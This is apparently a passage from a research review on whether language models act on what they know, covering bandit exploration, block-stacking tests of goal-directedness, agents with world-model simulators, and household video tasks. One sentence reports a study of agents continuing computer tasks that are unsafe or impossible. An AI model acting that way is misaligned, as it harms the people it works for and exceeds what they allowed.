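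Krishnamurthy and colleagues also warn against judging a player by individual choices. They counted a choice as greedy if the button had the best average so far. By that measure, UCB was greedy in 76% of steps and GPT-4 with the basic prompt in only 52%, yet UCB was far more likely to keep trying the best button. When they ran UCB for one choice on records made by other players, it was greedy between 55% and 84% of the time, depending on who had made the record. Schmied and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing each action with what UCB would do at the same point. Their percentages still depend on the record the model has created, as the neglected button shows.

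The 2024 results also limit what the try-all finding can show. One of the comparison programs pressed each button once and then always chose the one with the best average. In 48% of its runs, it never pressed the best button in the second half of the game, because one unlucky result was enough to rule that button out. A forced first round ensures that every button gets tried, but a player also needs to retry buttons that did badly at first. Near-optimal play over 50 steps doesn't show that a model would retry them.

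### Reasoning models

Gemma 2 and GPT-4 are old models that lack the training in long reasoning that is now common. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested three models that do reason at length, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, on games that people had played in earlier experiments. They distinguished random exploration, in which a player's choices simply vary, from directed exploration, in which the player picks an option because its value is uncertain.

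In a game with two options and ten rounds, reasoning raised the models' directed exploration to the level of 45 human players. A harder game had four options whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds, so an option that had been poor could become the best. The models explored less effectively than people in this game, although their regret was similar in some conditions. Zhang and colleagues only compared the models' choices with people's choices, so their results can't show whether the models knew which options were worth trying again.

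Later results suggest that models still commit early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents spent 50 rounds choosing which of two other agents to give a task to. Over 30 runs, most agents picked one partner within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stayed with it. UCB usually settled on the better partner after trying both. The agents had 50 rounds to compare only two partners, so lack of time can't explain the difference.

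In the recent study closest to the question of knowing and doing, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models, including GPT-5.4, to choose batches of laboratory experiments from seven existing datasets. The experiments tested, for example, variants of a protein or conditions for a chemical reaction. They are like the buttons of a very large bandit, except that similar experiments tend to give similar results. After each batch, the model saw the outcomes and chose again.

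The models wrote about exploring in 92% of their rationales but mostly chose experiments close to ones already in the prompt. Another language model rated how strongly each rationale aimed at exploration. This rating was unrelated to the novelty of the chosen experiments on two measures and only weakly related on a third, which tracked how much new ground a batch covered. Reasoning made the choices cluster more tightly around past experiments.

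Akke and colleagues argue that this result, which resembles a knowing-doing gap, is actually a competence gap. They think the models sincerely intend to explore and act on that intention, but are bad at identifying which experiments would be informative. As evidence, they report a correlation of 0.76 between the models' stated beliefs about the best ingredients and the experiments the models chose. Some of that agreement is expected, because a rationale usually argues for the choice that follows it. Exploration also returned when the researchers removed the past results from the prompt, which suggests that the models tended to favor whatever appeared there.

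In one comparison, they tested this explanation by giving the models a statistical tool that estimated how uncertain each possible result was, which supplied the knowledge the models seemed to lack. Stated intentions were then associated with more exploration, but the models still explored less than standard rules that used the same estimates, such as UCB. Missing knowledge therefore explains part of the shortfall. The rest resembles the Gemma 2 result, because the models had information about what was worth trying but stayed close to what they had already tried.

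## Block-stacking tests of how fully models use their abilities

A model that explores too little may be unable to tell what is worth trying, or it may have that ability and not use it. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues designed a test to distinguish these cases in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They measured each model's skill at the parts of a task, estimated how well it would do on the whole task if it used that skill fully, and compared the estimate with its actual performance.

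The tests simulate a table with three to five blocks of different heights. The model can reason before each action, such as picking up a block, stacking it on another or measuring it. Measurements are noisy, and in the published transcripts, readings of blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall are often about a centimetre off. The model is told in the prompt that repeating a measurement gives a better idea of the true height, and that it can take as many measurements as it likes. It therefore has the relevant causal knowledge and only has to act on it.

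### Actual results against expected results

Goal-directedness, as Everitt and colleagues define it, is how fully an agent uses the abilities it has toward the goal it was given:

goal-directedness = (E[R(π)] − E[R(π₀)]) / (E[R(π*)] − E[R(π₀)])

R is the return, a measure of success such as the height of the finished tower, and E is the average over many runs. π is the model's actual policy, and π₀ is a policy that picks an arrangement of blocks at random. π* is the policy that makes the best use of the skills the model showed on the parts of the task. A score of 1 means the model did as well as those skills allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

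Suppose the aim is to build the tallest tower from two blocks. Random choice gives 16 cm on average and perfect play gives 20 cm. The numbers for the two models below are invented.

| Model | Expected from its skills | Actual | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18.0 cm | 18.0 cm | 2.0 / 2.0 = 1.00 |
| B | 19.8 cm | 18.9 cm | 2.9 / 3.8 = 0.76 |

Model B builds taller towers, but model A makes fuller use of its skills. An earlier paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), scores an agent by how well a supposed goal predicts its behaviour. By that measure, an agent that tries hard but lacks skill can appear to have no goal.

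The expected result is the average of ten thousand simulated trials. Before the simulation, the researchers ask the model to estimate the height of a single block many times and record its errors. In each trial, a program generates a set of blocks, adds errors of that size to their heights, picks the two that then appear tallest, and records the tower's true height. A model that measures badly gets a low expected result, so its poor measuring doesn't count against it.

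### Four tasks, from measuring to building

The information-gathering task is the two-tallest-blocks problem, in which the main decision is how many times to measure. Suppose two blocks are 9.0 and 8.5 cm tall, and readings vary with a standard deviation of 1 cm. After one reading of each, the shorter block would look taller 36% of the time. This falls to 21% after five readings of each and 6% after 20. Each extra reading helps less than the one before, but extra readings carry no penalty in this task.

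In the cognitive-effort task, the prompt gives the blocks' heights and asks how to divide all the blocks into two towers so that the shorter tower is as tall as possible. There are three ways to divide three blocks, seven ways to divide four, and 15 ways to divide five. The task's parts are listing the divisions, calculating the height of the shorter tower, and picking the best division from a list that includes the heights.

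In the plan-and-execute task, the model must also build the towers. The software sometimes interferes by replacing the model's action with a different one or inserting irrelevant text into the conversation. In one published run, the blocks were 8.86, 5.10 and 8.17 cm tall. The model correctly worked out that the tallest block should stand alone and said it would build that. The software then made it pick up the wrong block. The model put that block down, picked up the tallest one, and stacked it on the 8.17 cm block. This left the shortest block alone, so the shorter tower was 5.10 cm tall instead of 8.86 cm. The correct plan was still in the conversation when the model departed from it, though the interruption may have made it lose track of which step it was on.

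The fourth task combines the others. The model must measure the blocks, choose a division and build it despite the interference.

### Which models fell short

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. They excluded reasoning models because these kept making up the environment's replies. Most of the eight were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, but the gaps were too small to be certain. The paper gives the scores only in charts, where these two appear to be above roughly 0.95 and GPT-4 above roughly 0.7. These scores leave little room for later models to improve on the test.

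Much of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the larger task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and got 9.65, 10.17 and 10.29 cm for three of them, values too close to rank the blocks reliably. In its rationale, it stated the knowledge it then failed to use, writing that it should probably take several measurements of each block but would proceed for now. It built a worse arrangement than it could have.

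Taking fewer readings can also be a good strategy. In another run, the same model measured the two tallest-looking blocks four times each and the other two once each, and it built the best possible tower. The goal-directedness score depends on the tower rather than the number of readings, so it doesn't penalise a model for skipping unneeded readings.

GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to a given specification, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan them. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were worse at building in isolation but built just as well within the larger task, a difference that final scores alone would not have shown.

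The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait. The researchers also had models stack 15 blocks, knocked the tower down partway through, and let them choose whether to stop or start again. One version of GPT-4 stopped after its five-block tower fell, while Gemini 1.5 Pro started again and stacked all 15. Persistence matched the goal-directedness ranking except for the Gemini models, a large exception because they were three of the eight models.

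### Encouraging and discouraging prompts

Everitt and colleagues also tested adding one of two sentences to Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompt in the information-gathering task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Neither sentence contains information about blocks or measuring, so new knowledge of the task can't explain the changes.

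Even with encouragement, the model did far worse than its skills predicted. Its score can still be near 1 because the score divides the model's improvement over random choice by the improvement its skills predict. For example, if random choice falls 4 cm short of the best tower, and the model falls 0.3 cm short where its skills predict 0.1 cm, its shortfall is three times what it should be, but it still scores 0.95 (3.7/3.9).

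*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten such prompts on five models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, with tasks ranging from programming to creative writing. Calling a task meaningless or futile reliably led to shorter answers, which another language model graded as worse. Encouragement, such as the promise of a $1,000 reward, helped some models and not others. A model may treat "there is no point in trying hard" as an instruction to write less. The results show that prompts can change how much of its ability a model uses, and that it is easier to lower this than to raise it.

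### Whether skill at the parts predicts the whole

The score depends heavily on the expected result. If the expected result is too high, a model that uses its abilities fully will still appear to underuse them.

The expectation may have been too high because the researchers tested most of the parts in short, fresh conversations, and models often get worse as a conversation grows. To check this, they led the Gemini models through the parts one by one in a single conversation, ending with the towers. The models generally did better this way than on the undivided task, so conversation length can't be the main explanation for the Gemini models, though it seemed to hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance.

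However, a model led through the steps doesn't have to decide what to do next. Combining skills may be a separate ability, and this check can't show whether a model lacks that ability or isn't making an effort. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, which was to measure first and then compare arrangements. But in three of the four tasks, the models needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

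Work on other tasks suggests that the problem is real. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) describes a model with add-on modules, each trained on a different invented computer language. The model solved 37 of 50 tasks that needed only the first language and 30 of 50 that needed only the second. If those successes were independent, it would have solved about 22 of the 50 tasks that needed both, but it solved four. With a baseline of zero, the formula above would give a goal-directedness of 0.18. But the model had to decide when to switch modules, and trouble with switching could explain the result without any lack of effort.

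Errors can also build up from step to step. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 could do the final statistical comparison in isolation but never succeeded at it in the full pipeline, partly because earlier stages had gone wrong. Everitt and colleagues' simulation accounts for this by passing each error on to the next step, but it doesn't account for models that lack the ability to combine steps. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks.

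This objection is stronger for the GPT-4 models' building results than for the measuring results. Taking a second reading requires no special skill at combining steps, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had written that it should take one, so the measuring results are better evidence of unused ability.

The expected result can also be too low, because a model may not fully use its abilities on the separate parts of the task either. In the printed transcripts, models asked only for the height of one block stopped after three or five readings, although they could have taken more without penalty. A model that always stopped after three, both here and in the full task, would get a perfect score of 1 on information gathering, so a perfect score doesn't prove that a model fully used its abilities.

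The models may also have understood the goal differently from how the researchers intended it. The prompt for the larger tasks asks for towers of "roughly equal height" before explaining that the shorter one should be as tall as possible, and a model could reasonably take "roughly" to mean that it can stop early. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) criticises behavioural tests of goal-directedness partly because goals are often underspecified in this way. Everitt and colleagues add that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A low score would then reflect a conflict between those goals and measuring carefully.

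A high score isn't always desirable either. *Just Do It!?* (2025) defines "blind goal-directedness" as an agent's tendency to continue a computer task even when it is unsafe or impossible. Its 80.8% average rate of blind goal-directedness isn't comparable to the nine-in-ten scores of the best block stackers, which measure how fully models use their abilities.

### Judging moves by the model's own map

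An agent can also fail because it has misread the situation, even if it makes full use of what it believes. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for this kind of failure in gpt-oss-20b, using the text-map setup that Okcu and colleagues later reused for their maze. They varied the grid's size and wall density, and compared each move with the shortest route.

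The researchers then trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The resulting map was correct for 70–75% of cells. It usually showed the agent and the goal within two cells of their true positions, but it showed walls poorly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on this map.

| Wall density | Moves right in the real grid | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
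|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| 1.0 (full maze) | 66.6% | 37.4% |

Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures occurred because the model misread the grid rather than because it lacked goal-directedness. This explanation fits worst in the full mazes, where the model made the most mistakes. Some of the agreement is probably due to chance, since two of the four directions in a fairly open grid often lead toward any given goal.

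There is also reason to doubt that the agent relied on the decoded map. If it had, its moves should fit that map better than the real grid, but on average they fit it worse (82.5% compared with about 87%). The model could still consult the text of the grid while reasoning, after the point where the probe read its activations. When the researchers altered those activations in a single layer, the model's choice of action didn't change.

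Arghal and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on probes. When the agent needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. The prompt explained what keys and doors do. The researchers suspect that the agent learned in training to associate keys in games with progress, and that this association sometimes overrides the stated goal. The effect was small, since 97% of all moves were right.

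### Stopping too early and too late in newer models

Arghal and colleagues also tried grids in which the agent had to uncover hidden cells by moving near them. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, retraced its steps needlessly and walked toward dead ends it had already seen. It reasoned mostly about its current position and neglected its past moves. The researchers give no counts. They suspect that the models lacked training on problems of this kind, which would mean that the models failed because they lacked the ability.

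*CAVEAT* (2026) provides a closer parallel to the block-stacking tests. It tested agents in simulated online shops designed to steer them toward worse products. The agents often chose well in a matched version without the steering, which plays a similar role to the tests of separate skills. In the hardest version, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time buying an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages of results when the best one was on a later page. Agents often wrote that they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs. This suggests that they misjudged how much searching the task required, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised that it needed more readings but went ahead without them.

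Other agents search for too long. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied smaller models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, that kept searching after judging their results useless. Telling them that they could answer without evidence, or that their steps were limited, changed when they stopped, but their judgments of the evidence still had little effect on that decision. A general reluctance to work would not produce this behaviour, since these agents did more work than their judgments called for.

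## Agents given an exact simulator of their actions' effects

When an agent makes a wrong move in a maze or builds the wrong tower, it may not have known what its action would do. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, reduced this uncertainty by giving agents a copy of their environment. An agent could use the copy whenever it wanted to see the correct result of an action before taking it.

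A world model is a component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It can be a separate program, as here, or part of the agent.

### Trying an action in a copy

At each turn the agent chooses up to three actions, such as "down, right, right", and whether to run them in the real environment or in a copy. If it picks the copy, the software clones the current state, runs the actions there and shows the agent up to three pictures of what happened, leaving the real environment unchanged. Real and simulated results go into the same record, which the agent reads before its next turn. An episode ends when the agent reaches its goal or has used 15 turns.

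There were four tasks. In FrozenLake, a character crosses a frozen lake to a gift box without falling into a hole. In Navigation, the agent walks through rooms to find an object. In PrimitiveSkill, it moves objects with a robot arm. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto marked squares.

Qian and colleagues tested nine models that can process images, from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), in three modes. In the hidden mode, the agent didn't know about the simulator. In the optional mode, it could choose to simulate or act. In the forced mode, the prompt told it to simulate every action before taking it. The table gives each model's success rate and the share of optional-mode episodes in which it used the simulator at least once.

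| Model | Hidden | Optional | Forced | Episodes with a simulation (optional mode) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | >99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
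| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Access to the simulator helped almost none of the models. With it, GPT-5 solved 64 tasks that it had failed in the hidden mode but failed 58 that it had solved in that mode, a net gain of six in 684 episodes. Llama 4 Maverick, which used the simulator nearly every time, solved 79 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 134 that it had previously solved.

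Not all of these changes can be due to the simulator. Qwen2.5-VL 72B used it in only one of 300 Navigation episodes, yet 93 turned out differently from the hidden mode, so simulated outcomes can't explain at least 92 of them. The optional mode had a longer prompt, which described the tool and gave examples, and each model attempted each task only once per mode, so the different wording or chance apparently changed many results. Qian and colleagues label every such change as the simulator "helps" or "hurts", which overstates its influence. Llama 4 Maverick's losses are too lopsided to be chance, although the longer prompt may have contributed to them.

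An agent that never consults the simulator doesn't have the knowledge it would provide. GPT-5 didn't use the simulator in 79% of episodes. This is more like the bandit players' failure to try unfamiliar buttons than like ignoring a known effect. Skipping the simulator may have been sensible, because using it had a downside.

### Why forced simulation did worse

Each simulation uses up one of the 15 turns. An agent that simulates once before every real turn gets at most seven real turns, while in the hidden mode the models averaged between 7.5 and 13 turns on Navigation. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o mini averaged 14.65 turns per episode when forced to simulate on Navigation, and 13.95 of them were simulations. That left less than one real turn per episode on average, and its success rate fell from 26% to 5%. The FrozenLake instructions for this mode told agents to simulate again if they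 were unsure about a result, which may have encouraged repeated simulation.

In Qian and colleagues' counts, every model used more turns in the forced mode than in the hidden mode (GPT-5 went from 7.7 to 11.3), and many of those turns changed nothing in the real environment. These counts cast doubt on their statement that the number of steps didn't differ meaningfully between modes and so was probably not a main cause. A fairer test would let agents simulate without using up turns.

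The turn limit probably isn't the whole explanation, though. With optional simulator access, Llama 4 Maverick took nearly as many real turns on the robot arm as without it (about 6.0 instead of 6.5), but its success rate fell from 40% to 32%. Forced simulation did help GPT-5 on FrozenLake, raising its success rate from 77% to 91%. The lake takes few moves to cross and one wrong step ends the episode, so checking moves first takes few extra turns and can prevent a failure. With 64 episodes, this is only modest evidence.

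The prompts also told agents that the simulator was "predictive, not authoritative", even though it was a copy of the environment. An agent that went ahead after a simulated failure might have been following this advice. The results may therefore understate how well the models would use a simulator they had reason to trust.

### What to simulate, how to read it and when to act

Qian and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how agents manage the simulator, rather than the quality of its predictions. They describe three points at which agents mismanage it.

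An agent has to decide what to simulate. Some agents simulated unnecessarily, and others didn't simulate when it would have helped. They also tended to test only the idea they already favoured. Qian and colleagues suggest proposing several candidates, simulating each, and comparing the results.

The agent then has to read the result correctly. Agents misread results mostly in a separate set of tasks, where models answered questions about pictures and could ask a video generator to show, for example, a chair moving to the left. Vague requests produced ambiguous pictures, which confused the models further. The generator also made mistakes, so these tasks are weaker evidence of whether models use correct knowledge. Optional access to the generator changed no model's average accuracy by more than a percentage point, and GPT-5 never used it.

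In the four tasks with the exact simulator, the most common failure was at the last step, when the agent has to stop simulating and act. Agents repeated the same actions or kept revising their plans without making progress. These failures come closest to a knowing-doing gap because the agents had already seen what their actions would do.

The evidence for this diagnosis is fairly indirect. The researchers read 60 cases, listed reasons why the simulator might help or hurt, and had GPT-4o pick the main reason in every case by comparing the runs with and without the simulator. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels in 49 of the 60 cases, but the researchers had used those same cases to write the lists. A more direct measure would count how often an agent took an action it had just seen fail in the simulator.

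Episodes with more simulations succeeded less often. This doesn't mean that simulating causes failure, because agents have more reasons to simulate on hard tasks and more turns to do so in long episodes.

Qian and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, leaving out Claude and Gemini because of cost. They only prompted the models, whereas *Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains agents to simulate outcomes themselves. Newer or specially trained models may do better than these nine did with an unfamiliar tool.

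### Letting the predictions choose the action

Qian and colleagues' agents could ignore the simulator's predictions. A designer can prevent this by having an ordinary program collect the predictions, score them and carry out the action with the best score. The agent then follows the policy described at the start, which weighs the likely results of each action and picks the one with the highest total.

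Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023) built an early system of this kind in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*. One of its tasks was to rearrange up to five blocks into given stacks. Software listed the legal moves, and LLaMA-33B, an early Meta model, predicted what each move would do to the blocks. A program then used Monte Carlo tree search to explore sequences of these moves. At each predicted state, it picked the next move to explore by the UCB rule, replacing a button's average reward with the reward the search expected from a move. Unlike Gemma 2 27B in the bandit test, the program can't compute the values and then choose a move other than the highest-valued one.

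LLaMA-33B solved 64% of 201 puzzles this way. When it wrote out a plan step by step instead, it solved about 3%, or about 5% when given ten attempts at each puzzle. GPT-4, a much stronger model, solved 48% by writing out a plan. However, the search software also listed the legal moves and rewarded each predicted state for the number of goal conditions it met. The plain model didn't have this information, so some of the improvement came from the information rather than from acting on predictions.

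Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, applied the idea to websites, where an agent can't take back an order it has submitted. Their system, WebDreamer, has GPT-4o propose several actions and describe briefly what each would change. GPT-4o then rates each predicted result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). A program averages several ratings and executes the winner:

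chosen action = the a with the highest score(sim(o, a))

Here o is the current page, sim is the prediction and score is the rating. On copies of websites, the success rate was 23.6%, compared with 17.6% when GPT-4o acted directly. On two sets of tasks on live websites, it rose from 26% to 37% and from 20.2% to 25%. The last gain amounts to five more tasks out of 104.

The predictions seem to have helped, because most of the gain disappeared when GPT-4o rated the proposed actions without first simulating their effects. Simulating two or three steps ahead also reduced the gain, because GPT-4o imagined taking actions that weren't available on the page it had predicted. The fixed procedure makes the agent act on its predictions even when they are bad. When a weaker model, Qwen2-VL-7B, made the predictions, the system did no better than direct action on two of the three sets of tasks.

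GPT-4o did better with its own fallible predictions in WebDreamer than without them, and slightly worse with Qian and colleagues' exact simulator than without it. This suggests that it matters whether the model or a fixed procedure determines how predictions are used. But the tasks, prompts and turn limits also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results came from the fixed procedure.

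In *MCP-Cosmos* (2026), an agent simulates calls to outside tools and collects the predicted results. Either a language model or a fixed algorithm then selects the final plan. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes systems that choose actions based on simulations from those that use a simulation to screen or rewrite an action the agent has already proposed.

Lehrach and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had a language model write a game's rules as a computer program, which a tree search then used to choose moves. This worked better than having the language model choose moves directly. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but found that a program could accurately predict the effects of moves in random games and still not be good enough to play with. This can happen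 when the program omits a rule that seldom matters in random play but often matters against a good opponent.

Outside games, people usually can't copy the environment or write down all its rules. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may be too large to fit in one prompt, so a language model asked to predict the next state may lack the detail that determines it.

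### The same predictions, used or ignored

A cleaner comparison would keep the agent's knowledge fixed and change only whether the agent acts on it. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) did this with an artificial network of 24 components instead of a language model. The system switched off each component individually, then 56 pairs, and recorded how much the network's output changed. From these records it learned to predict the effect of switching off untried pairs.

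It then made nine decisions, each time choosing which of six pairs to switch off so as to disturb the network least. Tomaszewski scored the choices by a version of regret that runs from 0 for the best pair on offer to 1 for the worst:

regret = (effect of chosen pair − smallest effect) / (largest effect − smallest effect)

In one condition, the system chose the pair with the smallest predicted effect. In another, it had the same predictions but chose at random. Average regret over 30 networks was 0.261 when it used the predictions and 0.383 when it ignored them, and using them gave lower regret in 24 of the 30. This comparison isolates the value of acting on knowledge better than any of the language-model studies, but its only baseline is random choice. Real agents that ignore what they know usually follow a habit instead, which may be better or worse than chance.

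A much simpler method did nearly as well. It stored the effect of switching off each component alone and added the two effects for each pair. Its average regret was 0.286, and the difference from the learned predictions was small enough to be due to chance. It found the best pair in 33% of decisions, compared with 27% for the learned predictions.

The two methods did well on different decisions. Some components backed each other up, so losing either one did little harm but losing both did a lot. The simple method adds the separate effects, so it misses this completely. On decisions involving such pairs, its regret was 0.329, compared with 0.012 for the learned predictions. On more ordinary decisions, where effects roughly added up, its regret was 0.006, compared with 0.211 for the learned predictions, so acting faithfully on a more elaborate model of effects led to worse choices there.

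### When the agent acts on its predictions and still fails

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) examined how much the structure of a world model matters when a fixed planner always acts on it. The tests used artificial systems of 10 or 20 variables that influence one another over time. Each action assigned chosen values to one or two variables. The planner predicted the next three steps for each of six possible actions and rejected any action predicted to bring a particular variable to an unsafe level. It chose the most promising of the remaining actions, or did nothing if none remained.

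Madapathi compared ordinary learned models with one that had a causal structure, meaning a separate rule for each variable and a learned map of which variables affect which. Madapathi scored safety violations on a scale where 0 is the rate of a planner using the true system and 1 is the rate of a planner whose model predicts that actions change nothing. With 10 variables, the causal model scored 0.25 and the best ordinary model 0.31, a difference that could be chance. With 20 variables, the scores were 0.41 and 0.53. The advantage was clearer for actions on two variables at once, which were absent from the models' training data (0.18 compared with 0.28 for 10 variables). A model with a separate rule for each variable can combine those rules to predict the effects of a new action.

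The causal structure helped only when it applied to the right variables. In another version, the model first translated its observations into hidden quantities and learned the causal map between them. It scored 0.68 with 10 variables, worse than every ordinary model. This version treated an action on the third variable, for example, as an action on the third hidden quantity, although nothing in training ensured that the two matched. The planner therefore acted consistently on predictions about the wrong intervention.

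An earlier version of the paper reported 36 times fewer safety violations for a causal model than for a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Madapathi withdrew this claim after finding that the causal model had learned a map with no connections. The old test also required knowing only that setting a variable to a value gives it that value.

Even when Madapathi supplied the true causal map, the planner scored 0.24 with 10 variables and 0.34 with 20. The planner still had to learn from noisy data how strongly the variables affected each other, and it started each prediction from a noisy reading of the current state. It always followed its predictions, so it had no gap between prediction and action, but small prediction errors were enough to make it choose unsafe actions.

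## Household tasks that pair a cause question with an action choice

The NetHack questionnaire covered dangers in general, so a model could know about a danger and still not notice it during play. In EMBER-Bench, Cai and colleagues asked about both a cause and an action at the same moment in the same video. They filmed 189 household tasks in first-person view, including cooking, cleaning and laundry. In many of them something goes wrong, such as a packet of wipes spilling onto the floor or somebody taking a kettle off its base before the water boils.

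In one video, the task is to prepare a plate of fruit with at least 12 grapes. While the person preparing it is wiping their hands, somebody else takes some grapes, leaving fewer than 12. The model sees the video up to the next decision and has to pick the most likely next action from four options. The correct option is to add more grapes, and one of the wrong options is to carry the plate into the living room.

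The cause question uses the same video, with four stretches labeled. The prompt states that the next action is to add grapes, and the model has to pick the stretch containing the incident that made this necessary. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, got the action question wrong when it answered directly, choosing to carry the plate into the living room.

There were 548 action questions and 151 cause questions. Each cause question was paired with an action question about the same decision point. The other action questions had no partner because no single mishap explained the right action. The models answered every question in a separate conversation, so their answer to one question in a pair couldn't affect their answer to the other.

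Gemini 3.8 Flash had the best overall score of the 16 models, 61.2%, with 58.4% on actions and 71.5% on causes. Two people who answered all the questions averaged 98.3% and made no mistakes on causes, so unclear questions can't explain much of the models' shortfall. The models also needed the video, since they averaged 26.5% on actions when they saw only its last frame, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

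Cai and colleagues measured these scores with the models' reasoning turned off where possible and set to the lowest level elsewhere, and they prompted the models to output only a letter. According to Google DeepMind's official description of the model, *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), users can adjust how much effort it spends. It might do better at a higher setting.

### Right causes without better actions

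The 16 models gave 2,416 pairs of answers. The last column of the table shows the results expected if getting the cause right were independent of getting the action right.

| Cause | Action | Share of pairs | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 16.3% | 16.5% |
| right | wrong | 32.3% | 32.2% |
| wrong | right | 17.5% | 17.4% |
| wrong | wrong | 33.8% | 33.9% |

The models chose the right action about as often when they had the cause right (33.6%) as when they had it wrong (34.2%). Allowing for chance, their true accuracy in choosing actions could be anywhere from about eight points lower to six points higher when they had the cause right.

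Models that did well on causes also tended to do well on actions, which should have produced a positive link between the two in the pooled answers. When Cai and colleagues adjusted for differences between models, actions were 2.7 points less accurate when the cause answer was right. The gap was 3.5 points when they also adjusted for question difficulty. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the second estimate rules out a benefit of more than about 0.6 points.

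Action accuracy on these pairs was only 34%, so guessing could have hidden a real link between knowing the cause and knowing the action. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. The models would then have known the action in about 12% of cases and the cause in about 32%. If they had known the cause every time they knew the action, they would have chosen the right action 43% of the time when they got the cause right and 25% when they got it wrong. The data rule out a difference that large.

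The timing of the mishaps also suggests that the models weren't using them to choose actions. Cause accuracy was 59.0% when the mishap had ended less than eight seconds before the decision, and 43.5% when it had ended more than 30 seconds before. Action accuracy didn't fall in the same way, as it should have if the models had chosen actions by recalling the mishap.

Some of the published wrong answers continue the original task. In another video, a rubbish bin has fallen over and scattered its contents, and the model chose to keep straightening a quilt. The wording may encourage this, because the question is about the "most likely" next action. People usually carry a finished fruit plate into the living room, for example, but a model that answers from what usually happens will miss the cases where a mishap has changed what needs doing.

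### One cause, several possible actions

Knowing what went wrong isn't always enough to determine what to do next. Cai and colleagues illustrate their labelling with a cook who knocks slices of cucumber onto the floor. The cook picks them up, throws them away, wipes the floor, fetches a fresh cucumber and slices it. The accident explains all of these steps, so a model could identify it correctly and still not know which step comes next. Li and colleagues test whether correct answers are enough to determine the action. Cause questions of this kind fail that test unless the four options happen to exclude the other steps.

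In one published mistake, a bottle of soda has fallen, and foam runs over the top when someone loosens the cap. The right action is to wipe up the foam, but Qwen3.8 27B, an open model from Alibaba, chose to turn the cap to release the trapped gas. Both actions are sensible responses to the fall. The model may have understood what had happened but misjudged how much of the recovery was already done.

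### Writing down the consequences

Cai and colleagues gave six of the models the 151 paired action questions in three versions to find out what information they lacked. The first version had only the video. The second added a written log of every completed step, with its timing. The third also included notes on the cause and consequence of each mishap.

For example, one log entry records that an arm hit a clean apple on a table. The note for the third version gives the cause in nearly the same words and adds that the apple rolled onto the ground, but includes no instruction about what to do with it.

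The models averaged about 36% with the video alone and 38% with the log, a gain of 1.6 points. The notes added a further 13.0 points, bringing the average to about 51%. Since the log barely helped, either keeping track of completed steps, as in the soda example, was rarely the main difficulty, or the models made poor use of the log.

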